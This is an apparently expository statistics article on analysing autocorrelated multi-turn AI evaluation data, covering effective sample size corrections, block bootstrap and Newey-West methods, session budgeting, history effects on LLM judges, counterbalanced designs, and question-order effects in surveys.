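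| Autocorrelation of the label | Effective sample size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.50 |

The last row uses the one-series formula. This formula suits a label that is constant within each conversation, such as which system prompt was used, but it overcorrects for a label that changes from turn to turn. The revised version of the paper uses a correction based on both series.

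Manipulation labels within the same conversation are probably substantially correlated. The annotating model read 30 turns at a time in one context, so its labels could influence one another. It marked 29% of turns as manipulative in the conversations Schessl used for exploration and 9% in the held-out ones. If turns were independent, the standard error of the second figure would be under one percentage point, far smaller than the 20-point gap. Unless the split was deliberately uneven, manipulation must be concentrated in certain conversations.

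Bartlett's formula also contradicts a thought experiment in the first version. Schessl imagines replacing the labels with coin flips and expects the uncorrected test to give false positives about 70% of the time for the most autocorrelated metrics. But coin flips have no autocorrelation, so the product $\rho_x\rho_y$ is zero and the false positive rate should be 5%.

Economists have run a similar experiment. They often estimate a law's effect by comparing how an outcome changed in states that passed it and in states that didn't. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) invented laws at random and looked for their effects on women's wages in 50 US states over 21 years. When an invented law stayed in force once passed, the standard test found a significant effect 49% of the time. When the law was instead in force in ten randomly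 chosen years, the test found a significant effect 5% of the time, although the wages were just as autocorrelated.

Afyouni and colleagues found the same pattern in brain scans. They correlated the signal from one region of a person's brain with signals from 114 regions of another person's brain, so any association had to be due to chance. Forty regions were significant under the uncorrected test, but only three were under their corrected test, which also accounts for correlations between the two series at different lags. The correction changed nothing for one region with almost no autocorrelation, even though the signal from the first brain was strongly autocorrelated.

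The formula has consequences in the other direction as well. Schessl's first version states that ignoring dependence always inflates significance and never deflates it. If one series has positive autocorrelation and the other negative, $\rho_x\rho_y$ is negative and the effective sample size exceeds the actual one. With the lowest value in the revised paper, −0.393, and a label at 0.5, 100 turns would be worth about 149 independent ones. Stan's *Effective sample size*, a page of documentation for statistical software, notes the same for negatively correlated random draws. In a simulation with an outcome autocorrelation of −0.4, Bertrand and colleagues got false positives only 0.8% of the time from a 5% test. Such a test is too cautious and misses real effects. (If both series have negative autocorrelation, the product is positive again and the usual inflation returns.)

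Negative autocorrelation is easy to create by accident. Schessl recommends analyzing the change in a metric since the last turn instead of its level, which lowered one running total's autocorrelation from 0.93 to 0.12. But if the original scores are independent, their changes have an autocorrelation of −0.5, because each score raises one change and lowers the next. Analyzing changes also measures how much the metric moves between turns rather than how high it is. Comparisons of two conditions within the same session are another exception to Schessl's rule, because ignoring the session's shared level makes their margin of error too wide.

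### What the lag-1 estimate misses

Even with both series in the formula, the autocorrelations have to be estimated from short conversations, which makes the estimates too low. Deviations from a conversation's own average must add up to zero, so a high stretch has to be offset by low values elsewhere, and the series seems to reverse more than it does. In simulated series of 21 periods with a true autocorrelation of 0.8, Bertrand and colleagues estimated 0.62. The usual approximation for this bias, $-(1+3\rho)/n$, gives −0.16 here, close to what they found. For a 36-turn conversation with the same true autocorrelation, it gives −0.09, so an evaluator would estimate about 0.71 and compute an effective sample size 55% too large by the one-series formula. Averaging over 202 conversations doesn't help, because the bias has the same direction in every conversation.

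The formula also omits differences in level between conversations, because subtracting each conversation's average removes them from the estimate. If a metric is pure noise within conversations but higher in some than in others, its estimated autocorrelation is about zero, and the formula treats every turn as independent. If the label also varies between conversations, the same product rule applies with intraclass correlations (ICCs). With an ICC of 0.2 for both the metric and the label and 58 turns per conversation (the average in Schessl's data), the variance grows by a factor of $1+57\times0.2\times0.2\approx3.3$.

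This may explain an odd result in the first version. For the manipulation label, all three significant correlations with rolling averages survived the correction despite autocorrelations around 0.91, while both correlations with compression-based metrics failed it with autocorrelations of only 0.11. Reducing 11,639 observations to 9,426 hardly changes a p-value, so the second part of Schessl's correction most likely eliminated these two correlations.

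That second part is a block bootstrap. The computer draws 202 conversations at random from the 202, putting each back after drawing it, so some come up several times and about 37% not at all. Each drawn conversation keeps all its turns in their original order. The computer calculates the correlation in this new dataset and repeats the procedure 2,000 times. If a few unusual conversations produced the original correlation, the new correlations will vary widely depending on whether those conversations were drawn. The p-value is twice the share of correlations at or below zero or the share at or above zero, whichever is smaller. Schessl counts a finding as robust only if both this p-value and the one from the formula are below 0.05.

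Because the bootstrap resamples whole conversations, it needs no model of how turns depend on one another. Bertrand and colleagues show how much this matters, using wage data with autocorrelations of 0.51, 0.44 and 0.33 at lags of one, two and three years. A first-order autoregressive series would have had about 0.51, 0.26 and 0.13. A correction that assumed such a series lowered the false positive rate from 49% to 24%, while a block bootstrap that resampled whole states lowered it to 6.5%.

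Speech researchers were resampling conversations well before Schessl's survey. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) compares the error rates of two speech recognition systems. Treating each conversation as a block gave confidence intervals about 1.5 times as wide as those from an ordinary bootstrap, so the data held less than half the information the ordinary method assumed. For meeting recordings, the intervals were twice as wide.

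A bootstrap block has to include everything that shares a source. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) tests models on conversations that each exist in ten languages. Its bootstrap draws all ten versions of a conversation together, because translations of the same conversation are far from independent.

### One long session and the Newey-West estimator

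An evaluator with a single agent run of 5,000 steps has no other sessions to resample. Economists are often in this position, because a country has only one history of inflation. Their standard tool comes from Newey and West (1986), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*. For the average of $n$ scores it estimates

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})\approx\frac{1}{n}\left[g_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{k}{L+1}\right)g_k\right]$$

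where $g_0$ is the variance of the scores and $g_k$ is the covariance between scores $k$ turns apart. The sum stops at a maximum lag $L$, since estimates at long lags are mostly noise. The weights decline in a straight line towards zero, which also guarantees that the estimated variance is never negative. Nothing in the formula requires the correlation to fade in the autoregressive pattern.

A small $L$ can make the standard error too small. In *HAR Inference*, Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018) criticize the textbook rule $L=0.75\,n^{1/3}$, which gives 5 for 200 observations. If scores follow an autoregressive process with a coefficient of 0.5, dependence triples the variance of the average. With $L=5$, the weighted sum is only 2.34 times the variance for independent scores, so the standard error is 12% too small even if every covariance is exact. Their recommended rule, $L=1.3\sqrt{n}$,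 gives 19 and reduces the shortfall to about 3%.

In their simulations of regressions with 200 observations, a 5% test with the textbook rule gave false positives 11.4% of the time under moderate dependence and 18.0% under strong dependence. The longer maximum lag, with critical values adjusted for it, lowered these rates to 7.9% and 10.8%. Both are still above 5%, and few conversations have 200 turns.

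Newey-West relies on a long series to estimate dependence, while the block bootstrap relies on having many series. A set of 100 independent conversations of 10 turns each has few lags for estimating the covariances, but enough conversations for a bootstrap or clustered standard errors. Joining the conversations end to end and applying Newey-West would be a mistake, because the formula would treat the last turn of one conversation as adjacent to the first turn of the next and would ignore any correlation between turns more than $L$ apart.

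For one long run, Newey-West is the better choice if the scores are stationary and their correlation fades well before the run ends. The margin of error then applies to the long-run average of that run. It can't include differences between runs, which may be large if the way a session starts affects its scores throughout.

### When the conversations are clustered too

Drawing conversations at random assumes that they are independent. Schessl's conversations come from a handful of people, each with their own habits, topics and ways of provoking a chatbot. In the revised version, one of the four users contributed 79.1% of the turns. If metrics or labels differ systematically between users, an average over all turns is about as uncertain as an average over at most 1.6 equally represented people.

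Resampling users would not solve this, because four are too few. Drawing four users from four with replacement gives only 35 different combinations, and nearly a third of draws would leave out the dominant user, along with four-fifths of the data. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) had the same problem with eight interviewees. It tested whether giving a model background information improved its transcripts of oral-history interviews. With recordings as the unit, the interval for GPT-4o's change in error rate was −1.1 to +1.0 percentage points. Resampling interviewees narrowed it to −0.1 to +1.0, though one would expect it to widen. According to the paper, the narrower interval should not be taken as stronger evidence, because it depends on a few people who happened to be in the sample.

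*DecisionTraceBench* (2026), a benchmark of spoken conversations with several participants, has 25 recordings. Some dialogues appear in two variants, so it resamples the 16 underlying dialogues. To compare two systems, it uses a test suited to small samples. If the systems were equally good, the difference between their scores in each dialogue would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test goes through all $2^{16}=65{,}536$ combinations of signs and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

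With fewer than about ten clusters, reducing each to one or two numbers is often best. Bertrand and colleagues averaged each state's data into one value before the law and one after it, then adjusted the test for the small number of states. This method worked with as few as ten states. Four users would still be too few for general conclusions, and Schessl's results are best read as describing these particular people.

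### What it means to lose significance

Failing a significance test doesn't show that an association is absent, though Schessl calls the 42% of findings that failed the correction "artifacts" in the first version of the paper. In the worked example, the correlation of 0.15 has an effective sample size of 22.2. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani, 2024) describes how to use the effective sample size in Fisher's transformation, which makes the distribution of a correlation roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}-3}$. The 95% interval then runs from −0.29 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with no association and also with a strong one.

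Schessl's held-out conversations suggest that some of the rejected associations are real. In the first version, 9 of the 30 associations that failed the correction were significant again in the 50 held-out conversations, in the same direction and with the correction applied. Without any true association, that should happen about 2.5% of the time, or for fewer than one of the 30. The revised rate of 9.5% is much lower than the original 30% but still above 2.5%.

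Findings that passed the correction replicated more often in both versions, but this supports the correction less than it seems to, because findings that pass a stricter test tend to be stronger. Demanding a smaller p-value from the uncorrected test would also have raised the replication rate. The associations in the comparison of 44 with 30 are also not independent, because they all come from the same conversations and many of the metrics overlap. Schessl doesn't report keeping any user out of the exploratory set, so the replication doesn't show that the findings extend to new people.

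A finding that passes the correction may still be a false positive, because Schessl allows for multiple testing only in the first stage, where turns count as independent, and then applies a plain 5% threshold to each remaining finding. The estimate and its interval are more informative than the word "robust". For example, smoothing the paper's strongest single metric over several turns doubled its correlation with the label from 0.08 to 0.16, but also raised the autocorrelation from 0.06 to 0.70. By Schessl's formula, the original correlation is about eight standard errors from zero and the smoothed one about seven, so the evidence became slightly weaker even though the effect was larger.

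### Dividing a budget between sessions and turns

An evaluator who collects new data can decide how many turns each session should have. Suppose starting a session costs $c_s$, for example to set up a virtual machine or recruit a tester, and each turn costs $c_t$. With $k$ sessions of $m$ turns, the budget is $B=k(c_s+mc_t)$. If all turns in a session are equally correlated, the variance of the average score is

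$$\frac{s^2}{km}\left[1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}\right]=\frac{s^2}{k}\left[\mathrm{ICC}+\frac{1-\mathrm{ICC}}{m}\right]$$

Replacing $k$ with $B/(c_s+mc_t)$ and multiplying out gives

$$\frac{s^2}{B}\left[c_s\,\mathrm{ICC}+c_t(1-\mathrm{ICC})+m\,c_t\,\mathrm{ICC}+\frac{c_s(1-\mathrm{ICC})}{m}\right]$$

The first two terms in the brackets don't depend on $m$. The third grows with $m$, because money spent on longer sessions buys fewer of them. The fourth shrinks, because longer sessions spread the starting cost over more turns. Setting the derivative to zero gives $c_t\,\mathrm{ICC}=c_s(1-\mathrm{ICC})/m^2$, and so

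$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_t}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{ICC}}{\mathrm{ICC}}}$$

If starting a session uses as much of the budget as ten turns and the ICC is 0.2, the best number of turns per session is $\sqrt{10\times4}\approx6.3$, or about six. The table shows what a budget equivalent to 1,600 turns would cover.

| Turns per session | Sessions | Scores | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 145 | 145 |
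| 6 | 100 | 600 | 300 |
| 10 | 80 | 800 | 286 |
| 30 | 40 | 1,200 | 176 |
| 70 | 20 | 1,400 | 95 |

The variance changes little near the optimum, and anything from four to ten turns keeps it within about 5% of the minimum. This helps because the evaluator rarely knows the ICC in advance. Someone who assumed an ICC of 0.05 when the true value was 0.2 would choose 14 turns, and the variance would be only 16% higher than necessary.

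The formula applies to estimating an average over equally relevant turns. To estimate accuracy at turn 20, every session needs at least 20 turns, and to estimate the success of whole sessions, each must run to its natural end. Six-turn sessions would use few resources and give precise estimates, but of a different quantity.

Later turns may also cost more, since the model has to process a longer history. If turn 2 costs twice as much as turn 1, turn 3 three times as much, and so on, the best number in the example drops from six to three.

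If the correlation between turns fades to zero as they get further apart, longer sessions are the better choice instead. Suppose starting a session costs as much as ten turns and the autoregressive coefficient is 0.5. A 10-turn session then costs 20 units and is worth 3.8 independent observations, while a 100-turn session costs 110 units and is worth 33.8, which is about 60% more information per unit of cost. Efficiency keeps rising with session length as long as the scores stay stationary. Long sessions are also better for comparing two phrasings within every session, unless the difference between the phrasings varies from session to session or one answer affects the next.

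The formula can leave too few sessions for a reliable bootstrap, whatever variance it gives. If recruiting a tester costs as much as 1,000 turns, the formula gives 63 turns per session, and a budget equal to the cost of 8,500 turns pays for only eight sessions. If all eight testers play through the same scenario, the results also hold for that scenario only.

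## A model that judges many items in one conversation

Companies use language models to review code, moderate comments and score the output of other models. Some companies pass many items through one conversation, so the model has its earlier verdicts in context when it judges the next item. Researchers can't easily tell from chat logs whether those verdicts change the next one, because the turns of a session may also share a topic or a user. They can test this by giving a model the same item with and without a history, as Temkit did in 84,088 requests.

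### The same item with and without a history

The 63 test items were pieces of code, forum comments and meals. Each category had seven clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad items. The models judged most items ten times in a fresh context and ten times after each of twelve histories, which combined four lengths (5, 10, 20 and 50 turns) with mostly "no", mostly "yes" or evenly split verdicts.

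Temkit wrote the histories in advance, with a correct verdict on every item. The models therefore wrote none of the verdicts that came before the test item, and any systematic change in their answers must come from the history. In real use, a judge's context would also contain its own mistakes, which this design leaves out.

The effect of a history on an item is its bias score:

$$\mathrm{BS}=P(\text{target answer}\mid\text{history})-P(\text{target answer}\mid\text{fresh context})$$

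The target answer is "yes" after a mostly-yes history and "no" after the other two kinds of history. If a model answers "no" to an item 4 times out of 10 in a fresh context and 6 times out of 10 after a mostly-no history, the score is +0.2. A positive score after a lopsided history means the model moved towards the majority verdict.

| Verdicts in the history | Target answer | Average bias score | Change in the chance of a "yes" |
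|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Half and half | "no" | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

The overall average is −0.054, the shift of about five percentage points that Temkit reports. This average combines scores with different target answers. All three shifts go in the same direction and average about nine points when the scores are converted to the chance of a "yes".

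Temkit reads the negative scores as a shift towards "no", but by the formula they mean fewer "no" answers. Two other results in the paper are consistent with the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of 13% on the code items in a fresh context, and both kinds of lopsided history raised it. The same model rejected five rude or inflammatory comments every time in a fresh context and accepted all five every time after ten mostly-no turns.

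Compared with a balanced history, a mostly-yes history made "yes" about five points less likely and a mostly-no history made it one point more likely, so the models didn't simply repeat the majority verdict. This part of the pattern looks like what psychologists call a contrast effect, in which a mediocre item seems better after a series of terrible ones. But even a balanced history raised acceptance by ten points, possibly because the examples showed the models how good an item has to be to pass.

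If so, some of the changed verdicts were improvements. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always rejected code in a fresh context, even though a third of the code items were clearly good, so some of its fresh-context verdicts were wrong. The bias score measures a change in the answer, whether or not the new answer is better.

### Uncertain items and missing answers

History affected uncertain items most. The average score was −0.135 for items on which a model gave mixed answers in a fresh context, with neither answer above about 80%, and −0.041 for items that always got the same answer.

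Mostly-no histories also had a larger effect than mostly-yes ones, with average absolute scores of 0.169 and 0.111, a ratio of 1.52. Both averages include chance variation, which doesn't cancel out when signs are ignored. With ten answers per condition, an item that a model accepts half the time would have an average absolute score of about 0.18 even if history had no effect. The signed averages in the table are better evidence, and they show the same asymmetry.

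In 15.3% of the comparisons, the most common answer after a history differed from the most common answer in a fresh context. For code, the figure was 29.3%. Some of these reversals would have happened by chance, since repeated answers in a fresh context didn't always agree either.

About 7% of the replies contained no clear "yes" or "no". Many came from Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 30B, which often wrote that the answer depended. Temkit excluded these replies, which made up 9.7% of replies in fresh contexts but only 6.3% after mostly-no histories. If the hedged replies leaned toward "yes" or "no", excluding a larger share of them from the fresh contexts would create a difference or hide one.

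Temkit tested how much the missing answers could matter by filling them all in to shrink the effect as much as possible, then to enlarge it as much as possible. The average score divided by its standard deviation was −0.17 in the original analysis, −0.025 in the first case and −0.32 in the second. After a correction for dependence, −0.025 would be indistinguishable from zero. Neither extreme is likely, and leaving out Opus didn't change the result, but the size of the effect is less certain than its p-value suggests.

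### Why fifty turns had no more effect than five

The average bias score was nearly the same after 5, 10, 20 and 50 turns. This rules out the possibility that each earlier verdict adds the same small amount to the shift, because 50 turns would then have had ten times the effect of 5. The experiment included no histories shorter than five turns, so it can't show how quickly the shift appears.

The curve would also be flat if a verdict's influence faded with distance, so its flatness doesn't rule out fading. If each verdict had half the influence of the one after it, the last five would account for 97% of the total effect of fifty.

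Temkit came closer to a real test by placing five turns with mostly "no" verdicts at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread throughout. The other 45 turns had balanced verdicts. The average scores for GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B on code were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, respectively, so the five turns seem to have about as much effect 45 turns before the test item as right before it.

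However, the filler could have produced these scores by itself. Fifty balanced turns gave −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama on the same items, an average of −0.375. A better test would follow the five verdicts with filler that has little effect of its own. General-knowledge questions could serve, since fifty of them moved GPT-4.1 Nano's score by only −0.05 and Llama's by −0.18 in a separate Temkit experiment.

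The data support a shift that is present by turn 6 and still there at turn 51. Equal correlation between all turns of a session may describe this better than an autoregressive model, in which the effect of a good or bad stretch soon disappears. Equal correlation is still only an approximation, since for Llama, going from 5 to 50 turns raised the probability of a "yes" on code by a further 4 percentage points after mostly-no histories and 13 after mostly-yes ones.

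A shift that every session shares changes the average score but doesn't make scores correlated. Correlation comes from differences between sessions, and those were small here. Suppose half of an evaluator's sessions have mostly-no histories and a 53% acceptance rate, and the other half have mostly-yes histories and a 47% rate. The intraclass correlation from this difference is about 0.004, and the design effect for 50 turns is only 1.2. Clustered standard errors would account for this correlation, but no standard error includes the nine points by which all the sessions differ from fresh contexts.

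The dependence in the study's own data comes mainly from reusing items and models. Temkit's reduction of 8,387 bias scores to about 870 independent ones treats the 63 items as clusters. The twelve models are clusters too, with an intraclass correlation of 0.026. Allowing for both, the variance of the average is roughly

$$s^2\left(\frac{0.066}{63}+\frac{0.026}{12}+\frac{0.908}{8{,}387}\right)\approx\frac{s^2}{300}$$

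For conclusions about new items and new models, the data therefore carry about as much information as 300 independent scores. The 95% interval around −0.054 runs from about −0.09 to −0.02. The largest part of the uncertainty comes from the number of models, so adding models would narrow the interval more than adding test items.

### Order inside a single prompt

An evaluator can also put all the items into one prompt and ask for a single answer. The order of the items may still affect the answer, but there are no earlier replies to influence it. The prompt yields one observation, however many items it contains.

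*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) gave fifteen models 2,000 short items at a time and asked which of two labels applied to more of them, for example whether most reviews were positive or negative. One label always applied to 1,100 items, so the right answer was the same in any order. The paper tested seven orders, such as all majority items first or all of them in the middle. Every model's accuracy was at least 40 percentage points higher in its best order than in its worst, and the gap for Gemma 4 26B A4B was 91 points.

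Picking the best and worst of seven orders exaggerates the gap. With about 30 runs per order, a model that guessed at random would show a gap of around 25 points. Two of the fifteen models also rarely finished within the length limit. But chance can't explain most of the gaps, and models generally did best when the majority items came first.

The reasoning that models wrote before answering suggests why. Chen and colleagues read 222 of these traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model mainly mentioned consecutive items from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. A model that counts only the first 200 items is always right if the majority items come first and always wrong if they come last. If the items were in random order, it would be right about 92% of the time, because the first 200 would be a fair sample.

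Order effects within a prompt are a poor guide to order effects across turns. In people, the effect of order depends on whether they give a judgement as the evidence comes in or only at the end. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Wu and Griffiths asked whether the same is true of language models and found that many differ from people in this respect.

### Counterbalancing

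Psychologists have long had to account for the effects of order, because they often test the same person under several conditions. They usually counterbalance the conditions, giving them to different people in different orders so that each condition comes early as often as late.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a judge accepts code with comments (A) more often than code without them (B). Half the sessions have A at turn 1 and B at turn 2, and the other half reverse the order. In a fresh context, the judge accepts A 60% of the time and B 50%. The table shows the acceptance rates with two kinds of carryover.

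| | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Turn 2, if A and B both lower the next rate by 4 points | 56% | 46% | 10 |
| Turn 2, if only A lowers the next rate, by 12 points | 60% | 38% | 22 |

With equal carryover, the averages over both turns are 58% for A and 48% for B. Counterbalancing gives the correct difference of 10 points, but carryover still leaves both rates two points below their values in a fresh context.

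The carryover also adds variance. The expected difference between A and B is 14 points in sessions that start with A and 6 in sessions that start with B. An evaluator can remove this extra spread by including the turn number in the regression, but if the size of the carryover varies from session to session, that variation remains as noise.

With unequal carryover, the average difference is 16 points, and the comparison is wrong however many sessions the evaluator runs. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, give the general result. If $\tau$ is the true difference and $\delta$ is the average carryover after B minus the average carryover after A, then

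$$\text{difference at turn 1}=\tau,\qquad\text{difference at turn 2}=\tau+\delta,\qquad\text{average}=\tau+\frac{\delta}{2}$$

Here $\delta=0-(-12)=12$, so the average is $10+6=16$. For the comparison to be right, the average carryover must be the same after A as after B, but it doesn't have to be zero.

### A Williams design for four conditions

Four conditions have 24 possible orders, but a Latin square needs only four. Each condition appears once in every session and once at every turn, so a general drift over the session affects all conditions equally. The simplest Latin square is ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. Its weakness is that B comes immediately after A in three of the four sessions and never immediately after C or D, so any carryover from A mostly affects B.

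A Williams design, which E. J. Williams published in 1949, also has each condition come directly before every other condition equally often. With four conditions numbered 1 to 4, the first sequence zigzags between the low and high numbers, giving 1, 2, 4, 3. Each of the other three sequences adds 1 to every number in the previous one, with 4 becoming 1.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
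| Session 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Session 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Session 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Session 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each of the twelve ordered pairs, such as A directly before B, occurs exactly once. Each condition also comes before every other one, at any distance, in exactly two of the four sequences. This second balance is useful if a turn influences distant later turns as much as it influences the next one. The evaluator repeats the four sequences with new items until there are enough sessions. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* explains that an odd number of conditions requires two squares.

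A Williams design for 200 different items would take 200 sessions of 200 turns each. Shuffling the items anew for every session is more practical, and it gives each item the same chance of following any other.

A Williams design doesn't correct for unequal carryover, because no condition ever follows itself. If A lowers the next condition's acceptance rate by 12 points and the other conditions have no carryover, then B, C and D are each lowered in one of their four appearances, and A never is. A's average therefore comes out 3 points too high relative to each of the others. Repeating the last condition of each sequence, as in ABDCC, BCADD, CDBAA and DACBB, fixes this. Each condition then follows every condition once, including itself, and all four averages fall by 2.4 points.

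This works if the carryover comes only from the previous turn and affects every condition equally. Penn State's *Higher-order Carryover Effects* uses the term complex carryover for an effect that also depends on what comes next. Temkit found something similar, with the same histories affecting uncertain items about three times as much as certain ones. If one condition contains more borderline items than another, even the extended design will give a biased comparison.

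### Asymmetric carryover

In 1973 the psychologist E. C. Poulton warned against testing the same people under several conditions at all, because exposure to one condition can change the effect of another. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, agreed that counterbalancing only partly solves the problem of carryover, since one treatment may interfere with another but not the other way around.

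Greenwald disagreed that separate groups are always the standard, because a single condition also creates a context. The best design depends on where the results will apply. People usually see several persuasive messages together, for instance on a newspaper's opinion pages, so an experiment with several may be more realistic than one with a single message. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who wants to know how a judge performs in batches should test it in batches.

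Researchers sometimes test for unequal carryover first and use both measurements only if they find none. Liu and Zhang use a survey to show that this is unreliable. In the survey, 453 people rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in one order or the other. The standard error was 0.033 using both answers and 0.070 using only the first. Liu and Zhang then subtracted 0.20 from the second answers of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. This shifted the estimate by 0.10, or three standard errors, but the test still found no significant carryover.

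The test for unequal carryover is weak because it can't use people as their own controls. The estimate of the wording effect uses the difference between each person's two answers, and the correlation $\rho$ between those answers makes it more precise. Unequal carryover shows up in the sum of the two answers, so the test has to compare sums between different people, and the correlation raises the variance of each sum to $2s^2(1+\rho)$. The standard errors in the survey imply that $\rho$ is about 0.56 and that the estimate of $\delta$ has a standard error of about 0.12, so the test could easily miss an effect of 0.20.

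Medical researchers try to prevent carryover instead. In a crossover trial, each patient takes two or more treatments in turn, with a washout period between them. Penn State's *Disadvantages* gives the example of waiting five half-lives of the drug, after which about 3% of it remains in the blood. Waiting doesn't help with a language model, because the text from turn 1 is still in the context at turn 50. Unrelated questions between items might dilute its influence, but this would need to be tested. Starting a new context removes the earlier text completely and requires no waiting.

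An evaluator can also measure carryover directly, rather than infer it from a weak test, by having the same model judge each item both in a fresh context and after a history. The carryover is the difference between the two judgments.

### What fresh contexts cost

Temkit recommends fresh contexts for decisions with serious consequences and says that they cost more. They don't always cost more, because in a conversation the model has to process the whole history again at every turn.

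Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Many charge less for cached tokens, which are tokens at the start of a request that the provider has recently processed. Suppose the standing instructions take 1,000 tokens and each of 50 items takes 500, including a short answer. The last column assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

| Arrangement | Input tokens | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
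|---|---|---|
| 50 fresh contexts | 75,000 | 30,900 |
| One conversation of 50 turns | 687,500 | 92,150 |
| One prompt with all 50 items | 26,000 | 26,000 |

In this example, the conversation costs the most even with caching. Fresh contexts can also run at the same time, while the turns of a conversation must run one after another. Putting every item into one prompt saves the most when the instructions are long and there is no caching. If the instructions were 20,000 tokens long, 50 fresh contexts would use just over a million tokens, while the single prompt would use 45,000.

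A fresh context helps only if the software doesn't put earlier results back into it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes pipelines that attach the previous score to a revised text before sending it to the judge. In tests with eight models and 20 texts, attaching the previous score lowered the scores that seven of the models gave.

Shuffling items that have to share a conversation prevents long runs of good or bad ones, but the verdicts still differ from those given in a fresh context. Temkit had three models judge all 21 items on a subject in one conversation, with their own earlier answers in the context. When good and bad items alternated, the average bias score was −0.116, close to the −0.101 for balanced histories written in advance. When the items ran from clearly good to clearly bad, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%, but this order can't separate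 the effect of history from that of the items' declining quality.

To save compute, an evaluator can judge all the items in shuffled batches and repeat only the close calls in fresh contexts. To find the close calls, the evaluator can run each item in a few batches with different orders and look for verdicts that change. A single verdict isn't enough, even a confident "no", because earlier items in the batch may have produced it. A random sample of the stable verdicts should also be repeated in fresh contexts, because this check would miss a shift common to all the batches.

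## Questionnaires given to models item by item or in one session

Researchers also give language models personality tests and opinion surveys, either to describe the model or to have it stand in for human respondents. These questions have no correct answer, so when the conversation history changes a reply, nobody can check which reply was wrong. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for such studies, lets researchers ask each question in a fresh context, ask them all in one continuing conversation, or put the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. According to *SCBO* (2026), most researchers who simulate survey respondents use one prompt per question.

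Pollsters have long known that people's answers depend on the questions that came before. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first, and the rest about Gore first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports that 50% said yes for Clinton when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's figures were 68% and 60%. Gore therefore led by 18 points when each man came first, but by only 3 when each came second. The second question leads people to compare the two men, which can also widen the gap between them. Among people who answered yes or no about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, Dole led by 21 points when each man came first and by 31 when each came second.

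### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer derived a prediction about such pairs, the quantum question (QQ) equality. The chance of answering yes to one question and no to the other should be the same in both orders, even if the order changes how many people say yes to each:

$$P_{AB}(\text{yes, no})+P_{AB}(\text{no, yes})=P_{BA}(\text{yes, no})+P_{BA}(\text{no, yes})$$

The subscript gives the order of the questions, and the answer to A always comes first in the brackets. The difference between the two sides is $q$, which should be zero. The Gallup respondents who answered yes or no to both questions split as follows.

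| Clinton, Gore | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 219 | 243 |
| yes, no | 20 | 11 |
| no, yes | 79 | 86 |
| no, no | 129 | 92 |
| Total | 447 | 432 |
| Yes to Clinton | 53.5% | 58.8% |
| Yes to Gore | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| Different answers | 22.1% | 22.5% |

When Gore came first, more people trusted both men and fewer trusted neither, but the share who trusted only one hardly changed. This poll alone is weak evidence because the standard error of $q$ is 2.8 percentage points. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using national surveys with 651 to 3,006 participants each. If the equality holds, any rise in "yes, no" answers from one order to the other comes with an equal fall in "no, yes" answers. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) report in *Quantum Cognition* that the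 two changes had a correlation of −0.82 across 70 surveys.

The theory borrows the mathematics of quantum physics without assuming that the brain is a quantum computer. In its simplest version, a person's belief is an arrow in a plane, and each question has two perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no. Answering a question turns the arrow onto the axis of that answer. If the yes axes of two questions are an angle $\theta$ apart, the second answer differs from the first with probability $\sin^2\theta$. This probability is the same whichever question comes first, because the angle is the same.

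The derivation assumes that nothing except the first answer changes the context of the second. A 1999 Gallup poll violated this assumption. It asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, and the interviewers explained each man's ban just before asking about him. People gave different answers about the two players 34% of the time in one order and 19% in the other.

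A much duller process also satisfies the equality exactly, as Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability $r$ and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If $a$ and $b$ are the two yes rates in first position, then

$$P(\text{different answers})=(1-r)\left[a(1-b)+(1-a)b\right]$$

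Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves this unchanged. With rates of 50% and 68% and $r=0.4$, the second-position rates are 57% and 61%, almost exactly Gallup's figures for Clinton and Gore.

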